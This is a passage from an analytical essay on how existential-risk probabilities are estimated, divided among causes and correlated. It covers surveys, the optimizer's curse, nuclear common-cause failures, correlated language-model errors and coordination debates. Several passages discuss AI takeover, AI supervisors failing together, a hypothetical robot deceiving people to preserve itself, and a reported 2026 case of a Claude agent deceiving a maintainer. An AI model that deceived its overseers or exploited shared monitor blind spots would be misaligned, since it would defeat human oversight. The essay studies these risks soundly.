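| Halfway adjustment | 7.5% | 11.25% |
| Full adjustment | 10% | 10% |

The two lists give the same answer only if people adjust completely. It may therefore help to ask for estimates with more than one list, especially when people have little evidence to move them away from equal shares.

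The form of the question can have an even larger effect. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the missing number in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

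titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first numbers that come to mind. Percentages suggest figures between 1% and 100%, while lightning suggests very long odds. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude. These were members of the public and not specialists, but the survey is a warning against treating a number as somebody's settled belief when a different question might have produced a completely different one.

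### Dividing the risk from AI

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The five scenarios were a takeover by a superintelligent system, two more gradual ways humanity might lose control, war, and misuse.

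On average, the researchers rated the scenarios about equally likely. This might partly reflect the bias that Fox and Clemen describe, because the researchers were unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. But they also disagreed with one another, and their differences largely cancelled out. An equal average can therefore mean either that people know too little to favour any scenario or that they favour different ones. The survey is several years old, and opinions may have changed.

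If Ord's 10% for AI were divided equally among the six categories, each would get about 1.7%. Engineered pandemics, at 3.3%, would then rank above every AI scenario, even though the total for AI would be three times as large. The longer list might be useful to someone deciding which single scenario to study, but someone comparing AI with pandemics should either add the AI scenarios back together or split the pandemics too.

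*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) is a more elaborate attempt at an exclusive and exhaustive list. It covers catastrophes related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any economically valuable mental work as well as a human professional. It sorts them by whether competition to build AGI is intense, whether AI improves quickly or slowly, whether one system or several come to dominate, and whether the AI is aligned with its operators. These four distinctions have two options each, which makes sixteen combinations.

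The analysis multiplies probabilities to get each combination's share of all AGI catastrophes. For example, it puts the chance of intense competition at 60%, fast progress given intense competition at 50%, a single dominant system given both at 60%, and misalignment given all three at 70%, so this combination's share is 12.6%. It then estimates how often humans have lost control of an AI system in each kind of catastrophe, and how often humanity could never recover.

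| Given AGI by 2070 | Humans lose control of AI | Humans keep control of AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity cannot recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AGI catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

About half of the existential risk therefore comes from catastrophes in which the AI remains under human control, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that AI made easier. On this basis, the analysis argues that funders should not focus only on loss of control.

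That conclusion depends partly on the rule for mixed cases. If a misaligned AI spreads confusion that leads to a nuclear war, the classification counts the war as a loss of control. If a third of the 5.7 points were mixed cases, the opposite rule would change the two shares from 5.7% and 6.0% to 3.8% and 7.9%, while the total risk stayed the same. Estimates that lay too close to equal shares would also produce nearly equal figures. Every probability in the tree of sixteen combinations is between 20% and 80%, and the analysis gives only point estimates, so it is hard to tell how much the answer depends on evidence.

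The total has problems too. It comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website, where forecasters gave a 38% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if this happened. Multiplying these gives about 17%, and dividing that by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 26%. This figure is too high unless every AI catastrophe by 2100 would happen in a world that had AGI by 2070. The list of catastrophes also includes permanent totalitarianism and a future with poor values locked in, which might not kill anyone. The forecasts leave those out, so the list covers more than the total does.

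The analysis also compares its cap of less than 5% for power-seeking AI alone with Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10%. The arithmetic shows that these figures conflict but doesn't determine which to revise. The cap is only as reliable as the total probability and its division among causes. If Carlsmith's argument for a figure above 10% is sound, it is also evidence that the total of 11.7% is too low or that loss of control deserves a larger share.

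Someone can also make AI's share look small by listing many rival causes, such as alien invasion, a deadly fungus, and a suicidal cult that takes over the world. Suppose they list 30 rivals, P is 20%, and they give each rival a 20% chance of being at least as likely as AI. The expected number of rivals at least as likely as AI is then six. Adding AI makes seven causes, so the counting bound seems to limit AI to 20%/7, or about 2.9%.

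This calculation uses the average number of rivals as though it were the actual number. But the doubts about the rivals mostly depend on the same thing, how dangerous AI is. If they depended on it entirely, there would be an 80% chance that AI is more likely than all 30 rivals and a 20% chance that all 30 are at least as likely as AI. The expected number at least as likely as AI would still be six, but the limit on AI's share would be 20% in the first case and 0.6% in the second, which averages 16.1%. If the doubts were independent, the average limit would be 3.2%, close to the arguer's figure.

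The 20% chance is another weakness, because the arguer has assumed it for every rival, however absurd. Doubling the list to 60 would reduce the apparent limit to 1.5%, and dividing "fungus" into species would reduce it further. Somebody could use the same trick to raise AI's total by dividing AI into scenarios.

### How often alarms fade

A low starting figure can also come from experience with false alarms. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel (2022) considers hazards that, after a little thought, seem like they might be a huge threat to human survival. Garfinkel thinks it reasonable to start from a probability of about 10% that such a hazard would lead to an existential catastrophe by default. From that starting point, much better evidence would have about a 90% chance of making people less worried.

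Some hazards are much easier to study than others. Climate change researchers have tested models, evidence about past changes in temperature and precisely defined concepts. According to Garfinkel, the case for concern about misaligned AI in 2022 relied on abstract arguments, rough analogies and observations of systems that would probably be very different from future ones. People could therefore stay worried about AI even if it posed little danger, because nothing had settled the question. Garfinkel did not consider this irrational, since a person should worry more about a serious threat they cannot rule out than about one that evidence has mostly ruled out.

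A commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* doubted the 10%. So many things could provoke that first reaction, the commenter wrote, that perhaps 99% of them would later seem implausible as threats to survival. Suppose the probability falls to 1% for those and rises to 100% for the rest. The starting probability should then be

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1.00 = 0.0199, or about 2%.

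This follows from a rule about updating. A person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing more evidence, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. If they expect that average to be lower, they should already have lowered their estimate. Suppose the starting figure is 10%. If 99% of alarms fade to 1%, the rest would have to rise to an average of about 900%, which is impossible. If only 90% fade to 1%, the rest need to rise to an average of 91%, which is possible. So 10% and 2% can both be coherent, and the disagreement is mainly about how often such alarms fade. Another commenter called the objection ungenerous for this reason, pointing out that one real threat among ten candidates would restore Garfinkel's figure.

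Garfinkel in effect answered this elsewhere in the discussion by limiting the 10% to "the absolute most plausible category of risks". For most alarms, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, he considers a starting figure below 1% reasonable. The most plausible category might include nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. Many serious people feared overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, and Garfinkel thinks a newcomer at the time might reasonably have given it about 10%, although it turned out not to be a major risk.

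Garfinkel used slot machines to explain why the list has to be short. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and the player starts by giving each a 10% chance of paying. The player never sees the payout but can use a machine's model number, if it has one, to look up whether it pays. If there are two machines and only the first has a model number, the player will probably learn that the first never pays. The second, still at 10%, will then look better because the player knows less about it.

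A commenter objected that a player with many machines would eventually identify one that pays and could forget the mysterious one. Garfinkel agreed that the story works only with very few machines. With five identifiable machines, the chance that none pays is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the mysterious machine will probably remain the best choice. With fifty, the chance is 0.5%. The argument about speculative hazards therefore works for a handful of serious candidates but not for a long list of equally plausible ones.

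The 2% limit from updating applies to a single hazard considered alone, and to failure probabilities as well as cause shares. Although it resembles the counting bound, it doesn't depend on whether hazards exclude one another. If it applied to each of a hundred hazards, their probabilities could add up to 199%. Failure probabilities could reach that total if the failures often coincided, but cause shares cannot add up to more than P. If P is 20%, the average share of the hundred hazards is at most 0.2%, a tenth of the limit from updating. An analyst can use both limits, but the counting bound applies only to cause shares.

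Both also leave open which group a hazard belongs to. AI could be grouped with worrying ideas in general, most of which come to nothing. Another commenter on Garfinkel's post instead put it in a much smaller group, technologies that could become more powerful than humans, and thought that a starting figure of 50% might be reasonable if people built one. That group has too few past cases to show what fraction of alarms fade. Garfinkel noted that people start from very different figures and that abstract arguments can change their views only to a limited extent.

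Some new evidence since 2022 has increased worry. Christiano's alarm in November 2026 was partly a response to the behaviour of real AI agents, which is more direct evidence than the analogies available to Garfinkel. This rise is consistent with the rule about updating, because Garfinkel expected clarity to reduce worry in about nine cases out of ten, and AI could be the exception.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

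Analysts often estimate each hazard separately and then look for the largest. The hazard that ranks first is likely to be one they have overestimated, because overestimating a hazard raises its rank. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), also by titotal, gives an example in which threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. An analyst estimates A at 2%, eight times its true value, and B at 1.1%, which is almost right. A then ranks above B only because of the error.

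To estimate the size of the effect, titotal simulated an analyst who ranks 100 threats. The true probabilities follow a power law in which threats become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in probability, and none is below 1 in 10 million. The analyst's estimates are on average neither too high nor too low on a logarithmic scale, but about a third of them are wrong by more than a factor of 100. The simulation caps estimates at 100%.

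In one run, the analyst gave the top threat a probability of 6.64% when the true figure was 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000. Ranking more threats increased the overestimate, because there were more chances of a very large error. With only ten threats, the median was a factor of about 1,000.

The reason for such a large factor is that a high estimate could come either from a large threat and a small error or from a small threat and a large error, and small threats vastly outnumber large ones. Let a be the number of factors of ten by which threats become rarer with each tenfold increase in probability, and let s be the standard deviation of the error in orders of magnitude. Combining the power law with the error by Bayes' rule puts the typical true probability about

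2.3 × a × s²

orders of magnitude below the estimate, as long as that is well above the minimum. Because s is squared, the result is very sensitive to how accurate the estimates are.

| Rarity (a) | Error (s) | Typical overestimate, ignoring the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | more than a billion times |
| 1 | 1 | about 200 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | about 390 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | about 14 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 2 times |

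The first row uses titotal's original assumptions. Without a minimum, the true probability would be more than nine orders of magnitude below the estimate, but the simulation has a minimum of 1 in 10 million. Most of the top threats are therefore near that minimum, which reduces the overestimate to a factor of 60,000.

A commenter, dan.pandori, replied that titotal's choice of parameters fully explains the result, because the true risks vary too little and the errors too much. titotal then reran the simulation with a wider spread of true risks and smaller errors (the third row of the table), and the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. titotal also argued that the errors are probably large, because experts' answers to some survey questions differ by eleven orders of magnitude.

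Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model practically excludes large threats from the start. Under the original assumptions, the chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more is about 0.1%, so almost any estimate of several per cent will count as an error. With the values from the rerun and the same minimum, that chance is about 27%, which makes the test much fairer. The overestimate is still large, but it is hundreds of times smaller than in the title, so the curse is much better supported than the factor of 50,000.

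titotal acknowledged that the power law was the weakest assumption and that nobody can check the model against true probabilities of extinction. The evidence for the power law comes mostly from comparisons within one kind of hazard, such as small and large earthquakes. Whether the probabilities of entirely different hazards follow the same pattern is another question. A commenter called Jim Buhler raised a related doubt. Someone assessing a new health programme can compare it with many similar programmes and expect it to be near the average, but it is unclear what average an existential risk should be near.

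Correcting for the curse also does not necessarily change the ranking. If every estimate is equally uncertain, the correction divides all of them by about the same factor, so the highest estimate remains the best choice, as the commenter MaxReith pointed out. The ranking can change when some estimates are more uncertain than others. titotal simulated 50 well-studied threats with a typical error of one order of magnitude and 50 speculative threats with a typical error of two orders of magnitude. The top speculative threat appeared 175 times as likely as the top well-studied one but was actually a quarter as likely. For comparison, Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. The simulation cannot show that Ord ranked them wrongly, because that depends on how uncertain each of his estimates is.

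This need not contradict Garfinkel's view that it is reasonable to worry more about speculative hazards, because the two arguments concern different kinds of number. Garfinkel's 10% is a considered probability that already includes a 90% chance of a false alarm. titotal's model produces raw estimates that leave out that chance, then corrects them. Applying the correction to a figure like Garfinkel's would count the chance of a false alarm twice. Christiano's 2019 estimate also began from the view that few things are so damaging, so it already included at least part of the correction. titotal found no sign that people who estimate existential risks explicitly correct for the curse, and doubted that informal modesty would produce the right adjustment.

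Averaging several people's estimates can reduce the curse if their errors are independent. Averaging four such estimates on a logarithmic scale halves s, so an error of two orders of magnitude becomes an error of one. In the table, that reduces the typical overestimate from a factor of more than a billion to a factor of about 200. But titotal suspects that early overestimates of AI risk influenced later ones within a small community. If so, the errors would be similar and averaging would remove little of them. Jack_S answered that many researchers became concerned about AI independently and on the merits of the arguments. Agreement among researchers is strong evidence only to the extent that they didn't get their numbers from one another.

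## How strongly failures go together

The counting bound is a good guide to failure probabilities only if the overlap number is close to 1. Nobody can measure that number for global catastrophes, because there are no past cases to count. But nuclear engineers measure something similar. A reactor has several pumps or generators for the same job, and sometimes one cause disables them all.

### Common-cause failure in nuclear power stations

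A common-cause failure happens when two or more components fail within a short time because of a single shared cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a handbook with several ways of calculating how likely this is. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failure probability, Q, into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

The first part covers failures that affect only this component, and the second covers failures that disable every component in the group. So β is the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from shared causes.

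Suppose a reactor has two backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed, and β is 2%. The chance that a shared cause disables both is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02%. The chance that both fail separately is (0.98 × 0.01)², or about 0.01%. The total is about 0.03%, about three times what an engineer would get by assuming independence. Shared causes account for about two-thirds of that total, even though they cause only 2% of each generator's failures.

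A β of 2% is typical for American reactors. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, analysed the NRC's failure records. From 1997 to 2015, about 2% of failure events in groups of two disabled both components, and about 0.5% of those in groups of three disabled all three. The fractions for 1991 to 2005 were about twice as high. With the 1997 to 2015 values, adding a third generator to the example cuts the chance of losing them all to about 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in a million if the failures were independent.

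Some components' failures are much more closely linked. Ma and Kvarfordt report the highest figure for travelling screens, which keep debris out of the cooling water. In a group of two screens, about 15% of the failure events caused by clogging in extreme environmental conditions disable both. This makes sense because a storm that fills the water with debris affects every screen.

Failures seem to be less strongly linked between separate systems. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, the NRC found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. But equipment that looks different can share a weak part. In 1998, pump packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven backup pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee.

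The best-known common-cause failure happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and twelve emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled eleven of them. Three reactors melted down. If each generator had independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing exactly eleven of the twelve would have been about 1 in 10²¹.

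The surviving generator was air-cooled and stood on higher ground than most of the others. Two more air-cooled generators also stayed dry, but the water ruined the electrical panels they needed. Although air cooling had removed one shared weakness, the generators could still fail together if their panels flooded.

### Losing every backup and losing at least one

A stronger correlation between failures makes it more likely that both generators fail but less likely that at least one does, and these two probabilities are easy to confuse. The table shows both for the two generators discussed earlier, each with a 1% chance of failing, as only β varies.

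| β | Both fail | At least one fails | Overlap number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1.01 |
| 2% | 0.03% | 1.97% | 1.02 |
| 15% | 0.16% | 1.84% | 1.09 |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 2 |

As β rises, the generators are more likely to fail together. Each generator still fails 1% of the time, so the failures are spread over fewer occasions, and the chance that at least one generator fails goes down.

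Whether correlation raises or lowers the risk of a disaster depends on how many failures the disaster requires. A reactor loses its backup power only if every generator fails, so correlation between those failures makes it less safe. The same is true of the four layers of protection that Cappelen and colleagues describe. By contrast, any one hazard on a list is enough for a catastrophe, so correlation between hazards lowers P if their individual probabilities stay fixed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a condition that links hazards, such as poor coordination, usually does so by making each of them more likely.

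The reactor data can give a rough sense of scale. Suppose each of ten hazards has a 2% probability of failure, and a fraction β of that probability comes from a cause that sets off all ten.

| β | P | Overlap number |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.09 |
| 2% | 18.0% | 1.11 |
| 15% | 16.0% | 1.25 |
| 85% | 4.6% | 4.3 |

Even with the highest value in the reactor data, the overlap number is only 1.25, so mistaking cause shares for failure probabilities would understate those probabilities by about 20%. Applying the 15% here is also generous, because it is for groups of two, not ten. For the overlap number to exceed 4, as in the earlier coordination example, about 85% of each hazard's probability would have to come from the shared cause.

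Global hazards may be less closely linked than reactor parts, because backup pumps often share a design, manufacturer and maintenance crew, while an engineered virus and a nuclear missile have little in common physically. However, the NRC's figures come from a method for internal events, so a typical β would not have reflected the risk of an external event that floods a whole site, as the tsunami did at Fukushima. War between great powers might be more like that tsunami than like a badly maintained pump, in which case the reactor data would be a poor guide to how much damage it could do at once.

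### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI provides more recent evidence, because researchers can put the same questions to hundreds of systems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured, for each pair of models, how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and from 71 models to another set of 14,042.

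Among the 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

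Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two students who had never met would pick the same wrong answers fairly often. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which is closer to what we need for the overlap number.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. If the models' errors were independent and each model had a 50% chance of being right, the chance of even one such question would be less than one in ten million. But on a few of these questions, nearly all the models gave the same answer and were marked wrong because the test was flawed.

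*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. All 15 models failed on 1.6% of the questions. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For comparison, 15 independent models that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

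Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that difference is legitimate, because competent judges should agree about unsuitable applicants. The rest could come from shared errors, which an applicant can't escape by applying elsewhere.

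These results apply best to using AI to supervise AI. A developer might have several models check another model's work and count each as a separate layer of protection. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. So three AI supervisors may give little more protection than one, and a takeover that requires all of them to fail may be much more likely than one would estimate by multiplying their individual probabilities of failure.

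That is a reason to raise the estimate for AI. But it is not much evidence that an AI takeover would coincide with a nuclear war or a pandemic, because exam questions test only whether systems of the same kind fail in the same way.

### Shared causes and chains of failures

AI could link different hazards if many institutions relied on the same few systems. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of failure modes, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions share models, infrastructure or decision processes. They treat the spread of a failure as a separate step, so anyone who claims that a local failure would become a global catastrophe has to explain how it would spread, why nobody could stop it, and why humanity could not recover.

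The difference between a shared cause and a cascade matters because the two can produce the same statistics. Suppose disaster A has a 10% chance, and disaster B has a 50% chance if A happens and a 1% chance otherwise. Either is enough for a catastrophe. B's overall probability is then 5.9%, the probability of catastrophe P is 10.9%, and the overlap number is about 1.5.

If A triggers B, preventing A lowers P to 1%. But the same figures could arise because a third condition makes both disasters likely. In that case preventing A would not affect B, and P would fall only to 5.9%. We can't tell the two cases apart from records of how often A and B coincide. We would need to know which happened first and what caused each, or see what happens to B when somebody prevents A.

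Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any probabilities, so we cannot use their analysis to work out how large the overlap is. They do show what an estimate would have to include. They point out, for example, that the same institutions may be responsible both for preventing a catastrophe and for recovering from one. A condition that weakens those institutions could then cause both defences to fail, even though they look separate.

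### Would clear warnings bring developers together?

Poor coordination is the shared cause mentioned most often. People disagree about whether developers and governments will coordinate on AI, and an exchange from 2019 and 2020 sets out the main positions.

Asya Bergal interviewed Rohin Shah for AI Impacts and reported that he put the chance of AI systems being safe without additional intervention at 90%. Shah later explained that this covered only the danger of AI systems working against human goals, and that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%. He was optimistic largely because he expected warnings. In his newsletter, he argued that problems would appear before AI became powerful enough to be catastrophic, and that developers would fix them because nobody wants to build an AI that turns on people. If everyone knew that building a very capable system carried a substantial risk of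 destroying the world, he expected developers to wait until they had solved the problem.

Shah was also less worried than most about a race between developers. Going a little faster gives a developer slightly more control over the future and makes extinction slightly more likely, which he considered a bad trade for everyone.

How bad a trade racing is depends on what a developer thinks of its rivals. Suppose racing raises a developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 60%, and there would be no risk of catastrophe without racing. If the developer thinks a rival's victory would be 90% as good as its own, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1 percentage point of risk. If it thinks a rival's victory would be only 10% as good, it would accept up to about 14 points. Shah said he would worry more if racing offered a larger advantage, or if developers disagreed about whether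 the risk was real. He added during the discussion that recent conversations with governance researchers had made him less optimistic about races.

Wei Dai, another researcher, compared AI companies with the energy industry, much of which had played down the dangers of fossil fuels. Wei Dai argued that AI would be very profitable and benefit many people, that experts would disagree about the danger, and that the subject could become as politically divisive as climate change. Wei Dai acknowledged that AI might be more like nuclear power, where a few accidents held back construction for years. Shah replied that climate change does little harm to the heads of energy companies personally, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. Wei Dai answered that some AI catastrophes would not affect everyone, such as those that ruin the long-term future without killing anyone soon.

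The commenter johnswentworth was more pessimistic. He saw no hope for coordination if AI was dangerous, because millions of people might each be able to build it. He later clarified that he meant a world in which AI abilities jump suddenly. If progress were gradual, he thought people could correct problems as they arose and would probably be fine.

His argument depends on how many people could build a dangerous system. If five companies could do it, and each had an independent 1% chance of breaking an agreement, the chance that at least one would break it would be about 5%. If a million people could do it, and each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of going ahead, somebody almost certainly would.

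johnswentworth expected that, once researchers had the key ideas, AI as capable as a person would run on an ordinary laptop. He added that training such a system might take more resources at first, which would leave fewer people able to build one. Shah agreed about the laptop eventually, but thought that systems needing more computing power would come first. If so, an agreement would have the best chance during that early period, while the number of capable developers is still small.

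Shah also thought developers would take the danger more seriously if they believed very capable AI was near and saw a system cause a problem while fully aware that people did not want it to. His example of such a warning was a care robot that pretends its patients are fine to preserve itself, until one of them dies. The 2026 evaluation in which a Claude agent deceived a software maintainer is a similar but milder warning.

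That incident alarmed Christiano, but Shah had predicted that developers would wait. In November 2026 Christiano still considered full-speed development a real possibility and hoped that governments might slow it. Shah could still be right, because he expected developers to hold back only once everyone knew that the risk was substantial. But Christiano's response suggests that a warning can be clear to some experts well before it changes what the whole industry does, which was part of Wei Dai's worry.

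### What would show that coordination drives several risks

Even if AI companies fail to agree, that alone would not make a failure of coordination a common cause of many catastrophes. A race between AI companies has no obvious effect on the safety of laboratories that handle viruses. States can also cooperate on one danger while bitterly divided on others. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

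Forecasts could provide some evidence of how strongly the risks go together. One person's probabilities are enough to calculate an overlap number if they include a failure probability for unnamed causes. The medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament can't be used this way, because they come from different people and leave out some causes. A new survey could ask each participant for all the probabilities needed.

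It could also ask for the probability of each catastrophe with and without a serious conflict between great powers. The table shows three possible sets of answers about AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. In all three, each catastrophe has a 4% probability overall, and the catastrophes are independent once we know whether such a conflict occurs.

| Chance of the bad condition | Each hazard if it holds | Each hazard if it does not | P | Overlap number |
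|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 3.7% | 11.5% | 1.04 |
| 25% | 13% | 1% | 10.8% | 1.11 |
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 5.0% | 2.4 |

As in the earlier coordination example, the overlap number is large only when the shared condition makes every hazard probable, which happens here only in the third row. A survey that covered only conflict in general might therefore miss the overlap, so it should also cover something more extreme, such as a complete breakdown of cooperation between the major powers.

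A nuclear war between great powers is itself a great-power conflict, so the two would go together by definition. An AI race could also cause a conflict instead of resulting from one. Forecasters could avoid some of these problems by estimating the chance of a serious conflict before 2035, and then the chance of each catastrophe after 2035 with and without such a conflict. They would still need to explain how the conflict raises each risk, since a third factor might cause both the conflict and the higher risk.

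Researchers could use historical records, rather than forecasts, to test whether poor coordination between countries is a common cause of nuclear, biological and AI failures. They could compare nuclear false alarms, laboratory accidents and serious AI incidents over time, adjusting for changes in reporting. If the cause is shared, all three should tend to get worse together after relations between the major powers deteriorate, and countries should also become slower to share warnings. If nuclear treaties collapsed while cooperation on pandemics and AI continued to improve, that would be evidence that each field has its own coordination problem.

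## Which quantity matters when choosing what to work on

Someone choosing what to work on wants to know how much their work would lower P, and a cause's share doesn't determine that. Suppose one risk has a removal effect of 1 percentage point and another has a removal effect of 10 points. At the same cost, one programme could halve the first risk and another could cut the second by 2%. The first programme would lower P by 0.5 points and the second by 0.2.

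This calculation works because cutting a failure's probability by some fraction lowers P by the same fraction of that failure's removal effect, provided the work is equally effective whatever else happens. The removal effect is therefore a good starting point even for work that cannot eliminate a cause. How the removal effect compares with the cause share depends on whether one failure is enough for a catastrophe or several must combine.

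### When any one failure is enough

Suppose any one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and eliminating one doesn't change how likely the others are. Then eliminating failure A prevents a catastrophe only if no other failure occurs, so the removal effect of A is the probability that A occurs alone.

Any sensible rule assigns those catastrophes to A, since there is no other candidate, and it may also assign A some of the catastrophes in which several failures occur. Therefore

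removal effect ≤ cause share ≤ failure probability ≤ P.

For hazard A in the first two-hazard example, these were 18, 19, 20 and 28 points. No removal effect is larger than the corresponding share, so the counting bound limits removal effects too.

In this case a small share does limit the possible benefit. If a cause has a share of 0.1%, a programme aimed only at that cause can lower P by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a large share does not guarantee a large benefit, because other failures may cause the catastrophe instead.

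### When a catastrophe needs several causes

Suppose that humanity could survive a great war or a global harvest failure, but not both together, and that the chance of both is 6%. Preventing either one would eliminate the full 6 percentage points of risk, so the two removal effects add up to 12 points. Dividing the risk equally between the causes assigns each one 3 points, half of what preventing it would achieve.

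Epidemiologists have a standard way of describing such cases. *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes, reports that in 1976 Kenneth Rothman defined a cause to include anything that "initiates or permits" a sequence of events leading to an effect, "alone or in conjunction with other causes". Rothman called a combination that inevitably produces a disease a sufficient cause, and its members component causes. A younger woman might have a heart attack through a combination that includes smoking and oral contraceptives, and an older man through a different one.

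*The causal pie model*, which applies Rothman's idea to biology, paraphrases his example of the lights in a house. The lights need a bulb, a wire, a switch that is on, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, there is no light, so each is responsible for 100% of it, and the five shares add up to 500%. Similarly, drinking contaminated water is not enough to cause cholera, but *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that it is a necessary factor if it is part of every combination of factors that causes the disease. Clean water would then prevent every case, however many other factors contribute.

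The attributable fraction of a disease is usually defined as the proportion of cases that would not occur without a given factor. It corresponds to the removal effect divided by P, and the fractions for different factors can add up to more than 100%. In the example below, P is 10% and the four combinations are mutually exclusive.

| What causes the catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| War and harvest failure | 4% |
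| War and pandemic | 3% |
| Harvest failure and pandemic | 2% |
| Asteroid alone | 1% |

Eliminating war would lower P by 7 percentage points, harvest failure by 6, pandemics by 5 and asteroids by 1. These add up to 19 points, or 190% of P. The third-largest removal effect is 5 points, even though the counting bound limits the third-largest cause's share to 3.3 points.

A corrected limit like the one for failure probabilities also applies to removal effects. Let q be the average number of causes, per catastrophe, whose removal alone would have prevented it. The removal effects add up to qP, so the k-th largest is at most qP/k. No removal effect can exceed P. In the example, q is 1.9. When every failure is sufficient by itself, q is at most 1, because removing one failure doesn't prevent the catastrophe if another is present.

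Attributable fractions can add up to more than 100%, because several factors can contribute to the same case. People often assume that they must add up to exactly 100%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* reports that people have inferred from the combined fraction of about 25% for the major breast cancer risk factors that the other 75% of the disease has no known cause. About 75% of cases would remain without those risk factors, but an undiscovered factor might contribute to nearly every case, including those in the 25%, so its own fraction could exceed 75%. Similarly, even if AI accounts for half of P, better international institutions might be able to remove more than half.

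The three layers of defence that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe provide a more realistic example. Since all three must fail for a catastrophe to occur, making any one of them perfect would eliminate the risk from a hazard, and halving any one layer's chance of failure would halve it. We can reasonably ask which layer would take the fewest resources to improve, even though it makes little sense to ask what share of the risk belongs to weak resilience.

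Redundancy can instead hide a cause's importance. In *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, Gatto and Campbell (2010) consider people who acquire all the components of two or more sufficient causes. Removing one of those sufficient causes would not have kept these people healthy, so a study that compares people with and without an exposure can underestimate how much disease the exposure causes. Gatto and Campbell note that such a study may even make a true cause appear harmless. Each failure in the coordination example has a similarly small removal effect, although each can cause a catastrophe.

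### Competing risks

A person saved from one cause of death can still die of the others. Statisticians call these causes competing risks, and they make it harder to judge progress against any one of them. Age-adjusted cancer mortality in the United States was essentially the same in 2000 as in 1971, when President Nixon declared war on cancer, and many people called the war a failure.

Over the same period, deaths from cardiovascular disease fell dramatically. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004), in *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, suggest that this might have kept cancer mortality high. People saved from heart disease may be unusually likely to get cancer, because smoking, obesity and heavy drinking raise the risk of both cardiovascular disease and certain cancers (Honoré and Lleras-Muney 2006, a supplement to the paper). Adjusting for age accounts for the older ages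 these people reach, but not for other ways in which they differ from the rest of the population.

When Honoré and Lleras-Muney dropped the assumption that the two risks were independent, their estimates of progress were much larger than earlier ones. They found that time until death from cancer had increased by about 10% for white men and 20% for white women.

The same selection could affect catastrophes. If poor coordination makes AI dangerous, the futures in which a technical solution prevents an AI catastrophe are disproportionately ones with poor coordination. Those futures would therefore have a higher than average risk of pandemics and nuclear war.

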